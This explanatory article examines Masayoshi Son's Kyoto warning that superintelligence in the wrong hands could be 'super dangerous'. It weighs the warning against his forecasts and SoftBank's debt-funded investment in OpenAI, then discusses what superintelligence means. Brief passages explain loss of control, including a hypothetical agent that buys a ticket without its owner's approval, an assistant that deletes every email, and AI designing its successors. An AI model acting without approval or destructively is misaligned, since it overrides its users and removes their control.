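# Masayoshi Son's warning about superintelligence in the wrong hands

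## What Son said in Kyoto, and where

Masayoshi Son is the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment and technology company. SoftBank is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. On Sunday 4 October 2026, at a science forum in Kyoto, Son said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust to control it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The remark drew attention largely because few investors have staked more on AI than Son or praised it more loudly.

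Son, 69, founded SoftBank in 1981 to distribute personal computer software. He later invested early in Yahoo and the Chinese retailer Alibaba, and bought the British chip designer Arm. He says his interest in thinking machines began at 17, when he saw a magazine photograph of a microprocessor and wept in the street, according to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, a Chinese write-up of his podcast interview with the investment firm Blackstone. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, reported that Son saw creating superintelligence as the purpose of his life. In June 2026 he signalled to shareholders that he meant to run SoftBank for another 10 to 15 years and to concentrate on AI models, chips, infrastructure and robotics, according to Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion*.

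An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, can turn a few notes into a letter to a landlord. Companies that build the most capable models are usually called frontier labs. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### The forum and the launch

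Son spoke at the Science and Technology in Society forum, or STS Forum, where leaders from government, universities, research institutes and industry discuss how science and technology affect society (정, 2026, *배경훈 "과학기술 정책, 대전환 필요한 시점"*). STSフォーラム (2026) announced its 23rd annual meeting for 4 to 6 October at the Kyoto International Conference Center. The 2026 theme was "Navigating Tectonic Shifts in Science, Technology, and Society", and Japan's Cabinet Office hosted a meeting of science ministers during the forum.

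Son spoke at an event on the margins of the forum, beside Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios had come to launch the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a US-led declaration that 17 countries endorsed. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the declaration aims to speed up discovery with "Super Intelligence" (since 29 September, the US government's official name for artificial intelligence in general), give researchers more access to advanced computing, and try new ways of funding science. Kratsios talked about automated laboratories in which robots run hundreds of experiments in parallel. Son's warning stood out more than it would have at a conference on AI safety, because the officials present had come to endorse a plan for using more AI in research.

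### The words

The remark became public through a Bloomberg report, "SoftBank's Masayoshi Son has rare cautionary note on AI safety". Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* on the technology news site The Next Web, takes both quotations from Bloomberg. The Chinese technology site IT之家 also credits Bloomberg, in *软银集团孙正义罕见发出AI安全警告，呼吁各国携手应对威胁* (2026). The outlets agree on the wording but did not confirm it separately, so its accuracy depends mostly on Bloomberg's reporting.

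In Constantin's article, Son said that superintelligence in the wrong hands can become "super dangerous". He also said, "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human." The article only paraphrases his call for trust between countries to keep the threat under control. The rough grammar of the longer quotation suggests that Son was speaking English and that Bloomberg did not edit his words.

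It is less clear whether "the wrong hands" is Son's own phrase. Constantin puts only "super dangerous" in quotation marks. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告*, puts the whole sentence in quotation marks, including "the wrong hands", so the phrase is probably Son's. IT之家 translated it with a word that means "lawbreakers". Nothing in the English supports this narrower reading, which leaves out a government acting under its own laws or a company that has broken none.

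The call for trust also changed from one report to the next. In Constantin's version, countries build trust to control a threat, while in IT之家's they build it to steer the technology together. The Indian weekly Organiser went further in *Soft Bank's Masayoshi Son flags AI risks; Urges global cooperation* (2026), in which trust is meant to let countries develop and deploy advanced AI collectively and so keep it from becoming a source of geopolitical competition. Rivals can agree to limit a danger without building anything together. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963 but went on designing new ones separately. Joint development would require more, because rivals would have to share the technology they compete over. Constantin's wording is the most modest of the three and the closest to the quotations in English, so it is the safest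 to attribute to Son.

### The rest of the speech

Most of what Son is reported to have said in Kyoto was optimistic. 卜 gives the fullest account. Son said that the capability of AI services would keep growing exponentially. Strictly, that means multiplying by the same factor in each equal period, so something that doubles every year is 32 times larger after five years. None of the accounts gives a rate or names the measure of capability Son had in mind, so his claim is more an expression of confidence than a forecast.

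Son said the technology that drives chatbots already helps AI services browse the web and write code, and uses more and more chips as it does so. These services are agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A chatbot asked about trains to Osaka gives an answer, while an agent given the same request may compare the fares and fill in the booking form. Son said AI would enter a "third stage" from 2027, in which it would be ready to help robots and other devices act in the physical world. He evidently counts chatbots as the first stage and agents as the second. The third stage is also a business plan, since robotics is one of the four fields he named to SoftBank's shareholders in June.

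Son's longest-range forecast was that by 2040 AI and machines able to learn would make up at least 20% of world GDP, or $46 trillion. According to the Chinese accounts, he added, "This is only the beginning." The two figures imply world output of $230 trillion in 2040, roughly twice what it is now. How much the economy would have to change depends on what counts toward the 20%. If it covers only the sales of companies that make AI and robots, Son was forecasting an industry larger than any that exists. If it also covers ordinary goods that factories make with the help of AI, the share could reach 20% with much less upheaval, because almost any business might qualify.

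Son had already presented the forecast on 14 July at SoftBank World, the company's yearly event for business customers, where the phrase was "AI-related", according to ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンクG孫会長「GDPの20％がAI関連に」、SoftBank Worldで15年後のAIビジョンを語る* (2026). His tone that day was much more combative. "To ask whether AI is a bubble is a foolish question," he said, according to Newsday (2026), and he compared doubts about AI investment to doubts about cars and planes. He was defending AI as an investment, which does not contradict his warning in Kyoto about its safety.

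### What the press added

Constantin writes that Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic and mentioned recent security breaches by AI models as background. Both points are the reporters' own. The first is a judgement that readers can check against Son's earlier statements. The second suggests a motive, and other outlets stated it more strongly as the story spread. IT之家 wrote that Son's caution truly reflected the worry the breaches had caused, and 卜's article presented them as the direct trigger of the warning, with no statement from Son to support the claim.

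Son does not mention a breach in any of the remarks these outlets quote. He may well have had the breaches in mind, since they had been in the news for months and his largest investment is in a company that builds such AI models. But his warning doesn't fit them well, because AI models carried out the breaches and a warning about the wrong hands is, on its face, about people.

### What the remark leaves open

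Misuse and loss of control are two different dangers that are easy to confuse here. Misuse is harm that people direct an AI to do, as when a swindler has a model write convincing letters in a bank's name. Loss of control is harm that an AI does against the wishes of the people responsible for it. A small example is an agent that is told to wait for its owner's approval before buying a plane ticket but buys it anyway.

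Misuse and misbehavior by the model itself need different remedies. The obvious step against misuse is to keep the most capable models away from people who would abuse them. That largely means guarding the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. Guarding the weights does little good if the model itself misbehaves. The remedy in that case is alignment, the work of making an AI's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. For example, a well-aligned assistant asked to tidy a crowded inbox files away the old newsletters. A badly aligned one might delete every message, which satisfies the literal request but not the user's intent.

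Son's two quotations suggest different dangers. "The wrong hands" suggests misuse by people who should not have been allowed such a dangerous tool. The remark about "human fight against human" may mean that the danger is the AI itself, because people usually stop fighting one another when they face a common outside threat, and Organiser and 卜 both report that Son contrasted human conflict with a greater threat from powerful AI models. He could also have meant a weapon so destructive that no country would gain by using it, which would again be a concern about misuse. The remark is too short to show which he meant.

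In the Blackstone interview, which the same Chinese site covered that October, Son said that people should not carry out cyberattacks and that technology has to provide the defence against them, which is a point about misuse. He also said that people must stop bad AI agents from misbehaving and teach agents what is wrong, which is a point about alignment. He seems to worry about both dangers without separating them very carefully, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from the exact phrase he used in Kyoto.

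Son also did not say whose hands would be the wrong ones. The phrase could cover criminals, terrorists, hostile governments, careless companies or any rival of the speaker. Listeners in Washington and Beijing could both agree with the warning while thinking of each other. The phrase also implies that some hands are the right ones, but in the published accounts Son does not say whose those are or who should decide.

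Cooperation is just as undefined. Trust between countries might rest on a treaty with inspections, limits on the largest training runs, a shared system for reporting accidents, or only regular meetings. Son is not reported to have proposed any of these, and it is unclear which countries he meant. The governments on the platform were there to sign a declaration with the United States. IANS and Constantin do not name China, the other leading power in AI, among the endorsers. Trust among the countries that signed would be fairly easy to establish, but it would leave out the most important relationship, the one between the United States and China.

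Son's warning raises several questions. How does it fit with his earlier statements and with the $64.6 billion SoftBank has put into OpenAI? What does he mean by superintelligence? He has put it at 1,000 and at 10,000 times human intelligence, and Washington had adopted the word in a different sense five days before he spoke. If the danger is misuse, who would the wrong hands be, and how would they get hold of such a system? Would anyone control a superintelligence, or would it act on aims of its own? Can governments that compete over AI build enough trust to control it, and should developers slow down until that trust exists? Son told Blackstone's interviewer that he did not favour slowing down, because he expects the progress of the technology to solve the problem.

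## Son's record and SoftBank's money in OpenAI

Bloomberg called the Kyoto warning uncharacteristic. That description is easy to check because Son has been predicting machines smarter than people for about a decade, usually in front of reporters.

### What Son had said before

On 27 February 2017 Son told the Mobile World Congress, the telecom industry's annual conference in Barcelona, that computers would exceed human intelligence within 30 years. By then, he said, a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's, and even a pair of sneakers would be smarter than its owner. According to Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, someone asked whether this could be dangerous for humankind, and Son replied, "If we misuse it, it will be a risk." If people used it right, he said, it could be a partner. This was a milder version of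 his Kyoto warning, which came more than nine years later.

Son did not talk about risk when he addressed SoftBank World in Tokyo on 4 October 2023, exactly three years before the Kyoto speech. He predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, in less than ten years. He said that by 2030 AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity, and that the results would include all vehicles becoming self-driving and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He asked the audience whether they wanted to be goldfish, his term for people who refused to use AI. Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) contrasted Son with the technologists who were then warning that AI might destroy humanity, and quoted nothing from him about danger.

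At the June 2024 shareholders' meeting, Son moved on to superintelligence, which he described as 10,000 times as intelligent as the cleverest person. Daniel reported that he called his earlier investments, including Alibaba and Uber, a warm-up for those in AI. Again, he was not reported to have said anything about danger. Around that time he said publicly that superintelligence would arrive within ten years.

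Son disowned that figure two years later, in a June 2026 interview with CNBC that Quartz summarised. He said that in mid-2024 he had privately expected superintelligence in four years but had given a more cautious forecast in public. He now expected it within two years. Both estimates point to mid-2028, so his private forecast had not changed. The admission makes his other public statements harder to interpret, since he evidently adjusts what he says to what he thinks an audience will accept.

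Son shortened his timeline because he had learned from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and from engineers there that an AI model was designing one of the company's future models. He argued that human engineers would eventually be unable to keep up, and that each model would then produce a smarter successor. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models, but its spokesperson pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. Early versions of that model had helped diagnose problems in their own training and evaluate test results. This is much less than designing a successor, though Son may well have heard about unpublished work at OpenAI. Many researchers regard AI that builds better AI as one of the main ways people could lose control of the technology. Son presented it as a sign that superintelligence was close, and Quartz did not report any worry on his part.

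At the shareholders' meeting on 24 June 2026, Son said, "I think it's blasphemy against AI if you say it's a bubble," according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). Some reports have "an insult to AI", probably a different translation of the same words. Earlier that month he had told CNBC that the AI revolution was probably 50 times bigger than the dot-com boom. The Next Web's *SoftBank's Son says calling AI a bubble is 'an insult'* (2026) called the comparison awkward for him because SoftBank's shares lost about 90% of their value in the year after February 2000.

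On 14 July, at the event where he called the bubble question foolish, Son also estimated that AI would need about $5 trillion of investment a year by 2040, according to AsiaOne's *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.4t per year by 2040* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. He expects AI and learning machines to contribute $46 trillion a year by then, so investment would be about a ninth of output, which would not look like a bubble. But both numbers are his own, and the conclusion depends on the second. He added that "Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward", according to Ono (2026), which uses the quotation as its title. The image comes from a Japanese saying about a person who spits at the sky and gets it back in the face.

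Son spoke about safety again after Kyoto, in the Blackstone interview that 华尔街见闻 covered in mid-October. When the interviewer asked whether his timeline had sped up, he gave no new date. As of early December 2026, the press appears not to have reported any later statement by Son on the dangers of AI.

Son's record supports calling the warning rare, but "uncharacteristic" goes a little too far. He had already said in 2017 that misuse would make AI a risk, and he did not retract that afterwards. His bubble remarks seem to contradict the warning mainly because both are about AI. A bubble concerns price, and a technology can be worth what investors pay for it and still be dangerous. His line about spitting upward is harder to reconcile with what he said in Kyoto, because it mocks people who condemn AI without distinguishing between their reasons. In context, though, Son was answering doubts about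 profits.

Son seems to have raised the danger himself in Kyoto, since none of the accounts of the speech mentions a question, whereas in Barcelona he was answering one. In Kyoto he also made the danger a matter for governments. His remedy in 2026 was for countries to trust one another, rather than for people to use the technology properly, as it had been in 2017.

### How the forecasts have fared

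None of Son's dated forecasts about AI has come due.

| Said | Forecast | Falls due | Reported remark on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Computers exceed human intelligence | 2047 | A risk if people misuse it |
| October 2023 | AI ten times as intelligent as all humanity | 2030 | None |
| October 2023 | AGI | 2033 | None |
| June 2024 | Superintelligence, public estimate | 2034 | None |
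| June 2026 | Superintelligence, revised estimate | 2028 | None |
| July 2026 | AI-related industries make up 20% of world GDP | 2040 | None |

Even so, Son's predicted date has moved earlier, from 2047 to 2028, while forecasts of a great technology often slip later, so that the breakthrough stays 20 years away for decades. The comparison is loose, because the 2017 forecast was about passing human intelligence and the latest one is about far exceeding it, but that difference makes the shift larger. AI has improved much faster since 2017 than most people expected then, and Son deserves some credit for being early, though less for precision. The forecast for 2030 will be hard to judge even then, because nobody has a way to measure the intelligence of all humanity, let alone ten times as much.

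Son says that at 17 he expected microprocessors to outdo the human brain in about 50 years, a prediction that would be due by now. The only evidence that he made it is his own recollection at 69, so it can't count for much.

His record as an investor is longer and easier to judge. Alibaba made him famous. SoftBank lost billions on the office-sharing company WeWork, and its main Vision Fund, which invests in technology companies, lost $27 billion in the year to March 2022 and $32 billion the following year, by Daniel's account. The dot-com years are probably the closest parallel to the present. Son was right that the internet would change commerce, but his shareholders lost nine-tenths of their money in a year. He has tended to be better at predicting where a technology was going than at judging what to pay for it, and the first skill matters more for a warning about danger.

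### What SoftBank has at stake

SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in September 2024. It made a much larger commitment in March 2025 and paid the last $22.5 billion of it on 26 December that year, raising its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). By then SoftBank had invested a total of $34.6 billion.

On 27 February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, in three instalments of $10 billion on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) puts its total investment after the deal at $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. At that price, SoftBank's stake would be worth at least $95 billion, and a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost SoftBank nearly $10 billion.

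Constantin compared the Kyoto warning with these payments and observed, "The spending has not slowed." That is true but weaker evidence than it looks. The payment SoftBank completed that October was the final $10 billion, due three days before the speech under a seven-month-old contract. SoftBank would have owed it whatever Son had since come to think about safety.

SoftBank borrowed most of the money for the latest round. In March it arranged a bridge loan of up to $40 billion, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term money. It drew $10 billion on the day of each of the first two payments, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). In September it decided to repay the entire $25.9 billion balance early, as it announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge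 Loans* (2026). But it had also just borrowed ¥1 trillion ($6.3 billion) by selling seven-year bonds to individual Japanese investors at 4.75%, the highest rate on its regular corporate bonds in 17 years, according to Seo's *We'll Pay 4.75% a Year* (2026).

Ten days before Son spoke in Kyoto, news came that SoftBank had raised $11.1 billion in dollars and euros in the largest high-yield corporate bond sale ever, according to Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026). High-yield bonds, also called junk bonds, pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrowers more likely to default. Constantin reports that the last $10 billion for OpenAI came from this sale.

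The dollar bonds pay between 8.625% and 9.75%, or about $940 million in interest a year. In June 2021 SoftBank borrowed at between 2.125% and 5.25%. Interest rates have risen generally since then, so the dollar notes of April 2026 are a better comparison. They paid 7.625% for about three years and 8.25% for about five, according to SoftBank Group's *Issuance of Foreign Currency-Denominated Senior Notes* (2026). Five months later SoftBank had to pay a full percentage point more for slightly longer terms. Some of that increase reflects higher borrowing costs worldwide, which Gulf Times links partly to the AI industry's own borrowing.

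Lenders had also become more worried about SoftBank in particular. The price of insuring its debt against default rose from around 280 basis points in June to more than 400 in late September, which meant that insuring $10 million of debt cost over $400,000 a year. Mark Chapman, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, calculated that Arm and OpenAI made up three-quarters of the value of SoftBank's assets. OpenAI had recently put off a stock market listing that SoftBank was counting on for cash. An analyst at the rating agency S&P was calmer, and thought Arm's strong share price made up for the delay for now.

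SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% even in an emergency, so how much it can borrow depends on what those holdings are worth. A hypothetical company with $20 billion of debt and $100 billion of holdings has a ratio of 20%. If the holdings fall to $55 billion, the ratio rises to 36%, which is over the emergency limit even though the company has borrowed nothing more. When OpenAI and Arm make up most of the holdings, a loss of faith in AI would reduce both the value of SoftBank's assets and its ability to borrow.

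SoftBank's latest results, published on 10 November, show a loss of ¥1.1 trillion ($7 billion) in the three months to September, after a profit of ¥2.5 trillion in the same months of 2025. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, reported that its shares had lost about a third of their value in a year, even after a jump of nearly 14% that day. SoftBank lost ¥768 billion in the half-year from April, including ¥597.2 billion from a review of power-generation equipment in the United States, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026). Changes in OpenAI's value can directly affect these results, because SoftBank revalues its OpenAI shares every quarter and books the change as a profit or loss.

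By December 2026, SoftBank had paid OpenAI the full amount it had promised in February and held about 13% of the company. It also owed a lot of expensive debt, which it can service comfortably only if AI investments keep their value. Few people have a stronger financial reason than Son to want the public to feel good about AI.

### What changed after the speech

If Son was newly worried, SoftBank might have acted differently, for instance by making its next investment in an AI company conditional on outside safety tests, giving a board member responsibility for the risks of its AI holdings, or spending less. It is not known to have announced any of these in the two months after the speech.

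The February announcement of SoftBank's investment in OpenAI mentions no safety conditions, only "customary closing conditions", the usual legal formalities before money changes hands. The full contract is not public and may contain more. Son's comment at the time did not mention safety either. He said the money would "accelerate OpenAI's research and ecosystem expansion, while advancing our own ASI strategy", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

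The timing may explain part of the silence. An investor has most influence over a company before paying, and SoftBank's last agreed payment fell due three days before Son gave his warning. Two months is also a short time for a company of that size to change a policy. But Son controls what SoftBank says, and it could easily have published a sentence saying that it will ask about safety before it invests. That it has not done even this suggests that the warning was not part of any plan.

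### Three readings of an investor's warning

The most favorable reading of Son's "super dangerous" remark is that he must have meant it, because it went against his own interest. Common-law courts usually exclude second-hand testimony, but they may admit a statement that was damaging to the person who made it, because people rarely invent things that hurt themselves. Son's remark seems to fit. SoftBank had just borrowed at over 9% from lenders who were already nervous, and OpenAI, its most important asset, was waiting to sell shares to the public. Alarm about superintelligence could bring regulation that delays OpenAI's products or frightens off buyers.

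But the remark probably wasn't against his interest. Son didn't name a company or ask for a rule that would bind one. He can warn about the wrong hands and still consider OpenAI's the right ones, and controls on who may build powerful AI could protect the firms that already build it from new competitors. The danger itself also threatens his investment. If criminals used an AI model to cause a disaster, governments might shut down much of the industry, and SoftBank would lose a fortune. An owner of 13% of OpenAI can therefore want the warning heeded for purely selfish reasons. Son may still be sincere, but his remark doesn't merit the extra credibility that courts give to statements against the speaker's own interest.

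A more sceptical listener would call it cheap talk, the economists' term for a message that has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. A call for trust between countries is hardly controversial at an international forum full of science ministers, and SoftBank changed nothing afterwards. Son could have said the same thing even if he weren't worried at all.

Cheap talk can still carry information when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can believe each other's hand signals because neither wants a crash. Son and the ministers would both like to avoid a catastrophe, so he had little reason to mislead them about whether one was possible. His warning also carried some risk for him. He had spent the summer ridiculing people who doubted AI, and anyone who wants stricter rules for OpenAI can now quote its most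 enthusiastic backer.

The third and most cynical reading is that the warning is an advertisement, and an effective one because it sounds like the opposite. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and that power is what SoftBank is selling. Son gave the warning in a speech in which he also promised exponential growth and a $46 trillion share of the world economy. A listener who accepts that superintelligence is near enough to be a threat has accepted the main premise of SoftBank's business.

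This explanation fits the record badly. If Son promoted AI by frightening people, his speeches should contain many more warnings. When he promoted it heavily in 2023, 2024 and the summer of 2026, he hardly mentioned danger and talked instead about goldfish, GDP and the dot-com boom. He has never needed fear to make AI sound important, and fear has drawbacks as a pitch to lenders, who worry more about what may go wrong than about how large the gains could be. The warning may have helped promote AI without that being his purpose.

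### How much the warning should count

The readings can be compared with a simple probability calculation, using illustrative numbers. Suppose a listener initially sees a 30% chance that an investor in Son's position is sincerely worried about superintelligence. Suppose also that a worried investor is twice as likely as an unworried one to warn the public.

Out of 1,000 such investors, 300 are worried and 700 are not. If 40% of the worried investors give a warning, and half that proportion, 20%, of the others do too, there are 120 sincere warnings and 140 insincere ones. So 120 of the 260 warnings, or 46%, are sincere. In terms of odds, the listener starts at 3 to 7, and the warning doubles this to 6 to 7, which is a probability of 6/13. Any two percentages with the same ratio would give the same answer.

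So a warning from someone with a large financial interest can raise a reasonable listener's estimate that the worry is sincere from 30% to 46%, still slightly less likely than not. People who disagree about Son's motives are in effect disagreeing about how much more likely a worried investor is to give such a warning than an unworried one. If the remark was against his interest, a worried investor might be five times as likely to make it, and the 30% would become 68%. If the remark had no consequences for him, both kinds of investor would make it equally often and the figure would stay at 30%. If warnings were mainly a sales technique, and unworried investors gave them twice as often as worried ones, the figure would fall to 18%.

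A ratio of about two seems reasonable for Son. He has long promoted AI, usually without warnings, and could easily have left this one out, which is a reason to put the ratio above one. But the remark was vague and SoftBank's conduct hasn't changed, so there is reason not to put it much higher. A costly step, such as SoftBank turning down a profitable investment because the developer would not allow outside testing, would justify a larger change of mind, because it would be much harder to explain unless somebody there was worried.

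By the same test, Son's financial interest is a much stronger reason to discount his bubble remarks than his warning. He had billions of dollars of bonds to sell, so he would have called AI a sound investment whether he believed it or not. The ratio is therefore close to one, and his confidence is almost no evidence of whether AI companies are worth what investors pay for them.

The 46% is the chance that Son is worried about superintelligence, and he could be sincerely worried but mistaken about the danger. He has unusual access to OpenAI's leaders and engineers, so his opinion about how fast the technology is moving deserves some weight, even allowing for his financial interest in it. Nothing in his record suggests that he is similarly well placed to judge who might misuse a superintelligence or how governments could stop them.

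## What "superintelligence" means

In Kyoto, Son said "superintelligence" and Kratsios said "Super Intelligence", and nobody in the hall could hear the difference. Kratsios, as a US official, was under orders to use the American name for artificial intelligence of any kind. Son has for years used his term for a machine thousands of times smarter than people, though none of the accounts of his speech includes a definition. Researchers have an older meaning, which most readers of the warning probably had in mind. Constantin counted seven European countries among those that endorsed the declaration, which contains the American name.

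### The research meaning

The classic definition of superintelligence comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This strict definition requires the machine to beat the best chess player at chess and the best novelist at writing novels. It would not qualify if even one person could match it at one intellectual skill.

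The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a slightly looser definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularized the term. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This allows a few exceptions but excludes a machine that is only slightly better than people. Bostrom left open how a machine would reach this level. It might think as people do but much faster, consist of a great many ordinary minds working together, or have better thoughts than any person could have in any amount of time.

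Superintelligence would surpass even AGI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company with an AGI could give it the work of a competent tax accountant. A superintelligence would find arrangements that the best tax lawyers had missed, and would be just as far ahead of the best chemists and military planners. The boundary is less clear in practice because software is easy to copy. A million copies of an AGI that worked well together might amount to what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, even if no single copy were a genius.

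### Good's argument that machines would design better machines

Good's definition has lasted mainly because of the argument he built on it. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every such activity also surpasses them at designing machines. Since people designed this machine, it should be able to design a better one, which would be a better designer still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build it before 2000.

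The argument that better machines lead to an intelligence explosion needs one more assumption. David Chalmers, another philosopher, stated it in *The Singularity* (2010) as the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, each new machine may improve on the last by less and less.

Suppose each system designs a successor that does more research per chip per day. If each generation raises this output by 50%, the tenth successor does about 58 times as much as the original. Now suppose the first successor gains 50%, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but output never reaches 2.4 times the original level.

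The history of research suggests that returns do shrink. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But training 18 times as many engineers takes decades, while a company can run 18 times as many copies of an AI model as soon as it has the chips. Shrinking returns may therefore slow AI research less than they slowed chip research.

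Another limit is the time spent waiting for training runs and experiments to finish. If that takes up half of a model's development time and greater intelligence can't shorten it, even infinitely fast designers would only double the pace.

The process Good described has started, in that AI already speeds up the work of the people who design AI, though it can't yet replace them. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Son based his 2028 forecast on what he had heard from OpenAI, and it also relies on Good's argument.

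### Ten thousand times smarter

Son has compared the 10,000-fold gap between superintelligence and people to the gap between people and goldfish. The number probably comes from a count of brain cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 8,600 times as many as the 10 million or so in an adult zebrafish, a small relative of the goldfish.

The figure of 10,000 may have started as an IQ score in Son's 2017 speech in Barcelona and later become a multiplier. According to some press reports, he predicted a computer with an IQ of 10,000, but others put it at 1,000 times the human average. These conflict, because the average IQ is 100 and 10,000 is only 100 times that.

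Neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but most are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. A zebrafish has about ten times as many neurons as a honeybee, but biologists wouldn't conclude from this that it is ten times as intelligent.

Son's own figures are also inconsistent. In 2023 he described AGI, which is supposed to come before superintelligence, as ten times as intelligent as all of humanity. If the intelligence of eight billion people can be added together, that AGI would equal 80 billion average people. His superintelligence would equal 10,000 very clever people, making it far less intelligent than the AGI before it. If intelligence cannot be added together, it is unclear what "ten times all of humanity" means.

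Others in the industry use similar numbers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). His worry about control would be just as serious without the number.

All such figures are problematic because "times" only makes sense on a ratio scale, which has equal units and a zero that means "none". Length has such a scale, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one whether they are measured in metres or feet. Temperature in Celsius does not, because its zero is the freezing point of water. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36.

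Like the Celsius scale, the IQ scale has an arbitrary zero. An IQ of zero would not mean a complete lack of intelligence, so a score twice as high does not mean twice as much intelligence. Testers set the average score at 100 by convention and give 15 points to each standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around an average. If they had chosen 500 and 100 instead, a person with an IQ of 150 would score 833, and the same answers would put that person at 1.67 times the average instead of 1.5. Many psychologists also doubt that the units are equal, so the step from 100 to 110 might be a different amount of ability from the step from 140 to 150.

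An IQ score shows how a person ranks among other people, so the size of the population limits how high a meaningful score can go. If scores follow the bell curve exactly, about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and only about eight billion people are alive. A score of 10,000 has no meaning on such a test. Bostrom made the same point in his book when he wrote that we would have no idea what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do.

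### What can be measured instead

Speed has a true zero, so it can be compared in multiples. Bostrom estimated that a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In one hour, it could do 10,000 hours of human thinking, or about five years of full-time work. But speed only multiplies the abilities a mind already has. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight. A cheap laptop already multiplies large numbers far more than 10,000 times as fast as any person, but that doesn't make it a superintelligence.

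Copies are just as easy to count. Ten thousand copies of a competent programmer would be a large software company with no salaries to pay. Whether they could match one brilliant programmer depends on the job. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won, although the crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone.

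Many researchers now prefer to measure the length of the tasks an AI model can finish. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that it had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

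At that rate, task length would grow 10,000-fold in four years. The tasks would then take a person about 135 years of full-time work, longer than a lifetime, so METR could no longer time people doing them. The trend could also break well before then. Still, this substitute seems closest to what Son has in mind, because it measures how much an AI can do on its own. Unlike "10,000 times smarter", it also comes with an error rate.

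Computing power measures what goes into a model, not what comes out, though it is a tempting measure because companies report it in large round numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's errors in predicting text shrank very slowly as the computing used to train it grew. By the paper's formula, 10,000 times as much computing cuts the standard measure of error by about 37%. That cut can make a useless model useful, but no simple rule converts it into how many times smarter the model is.

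### The official American meaning

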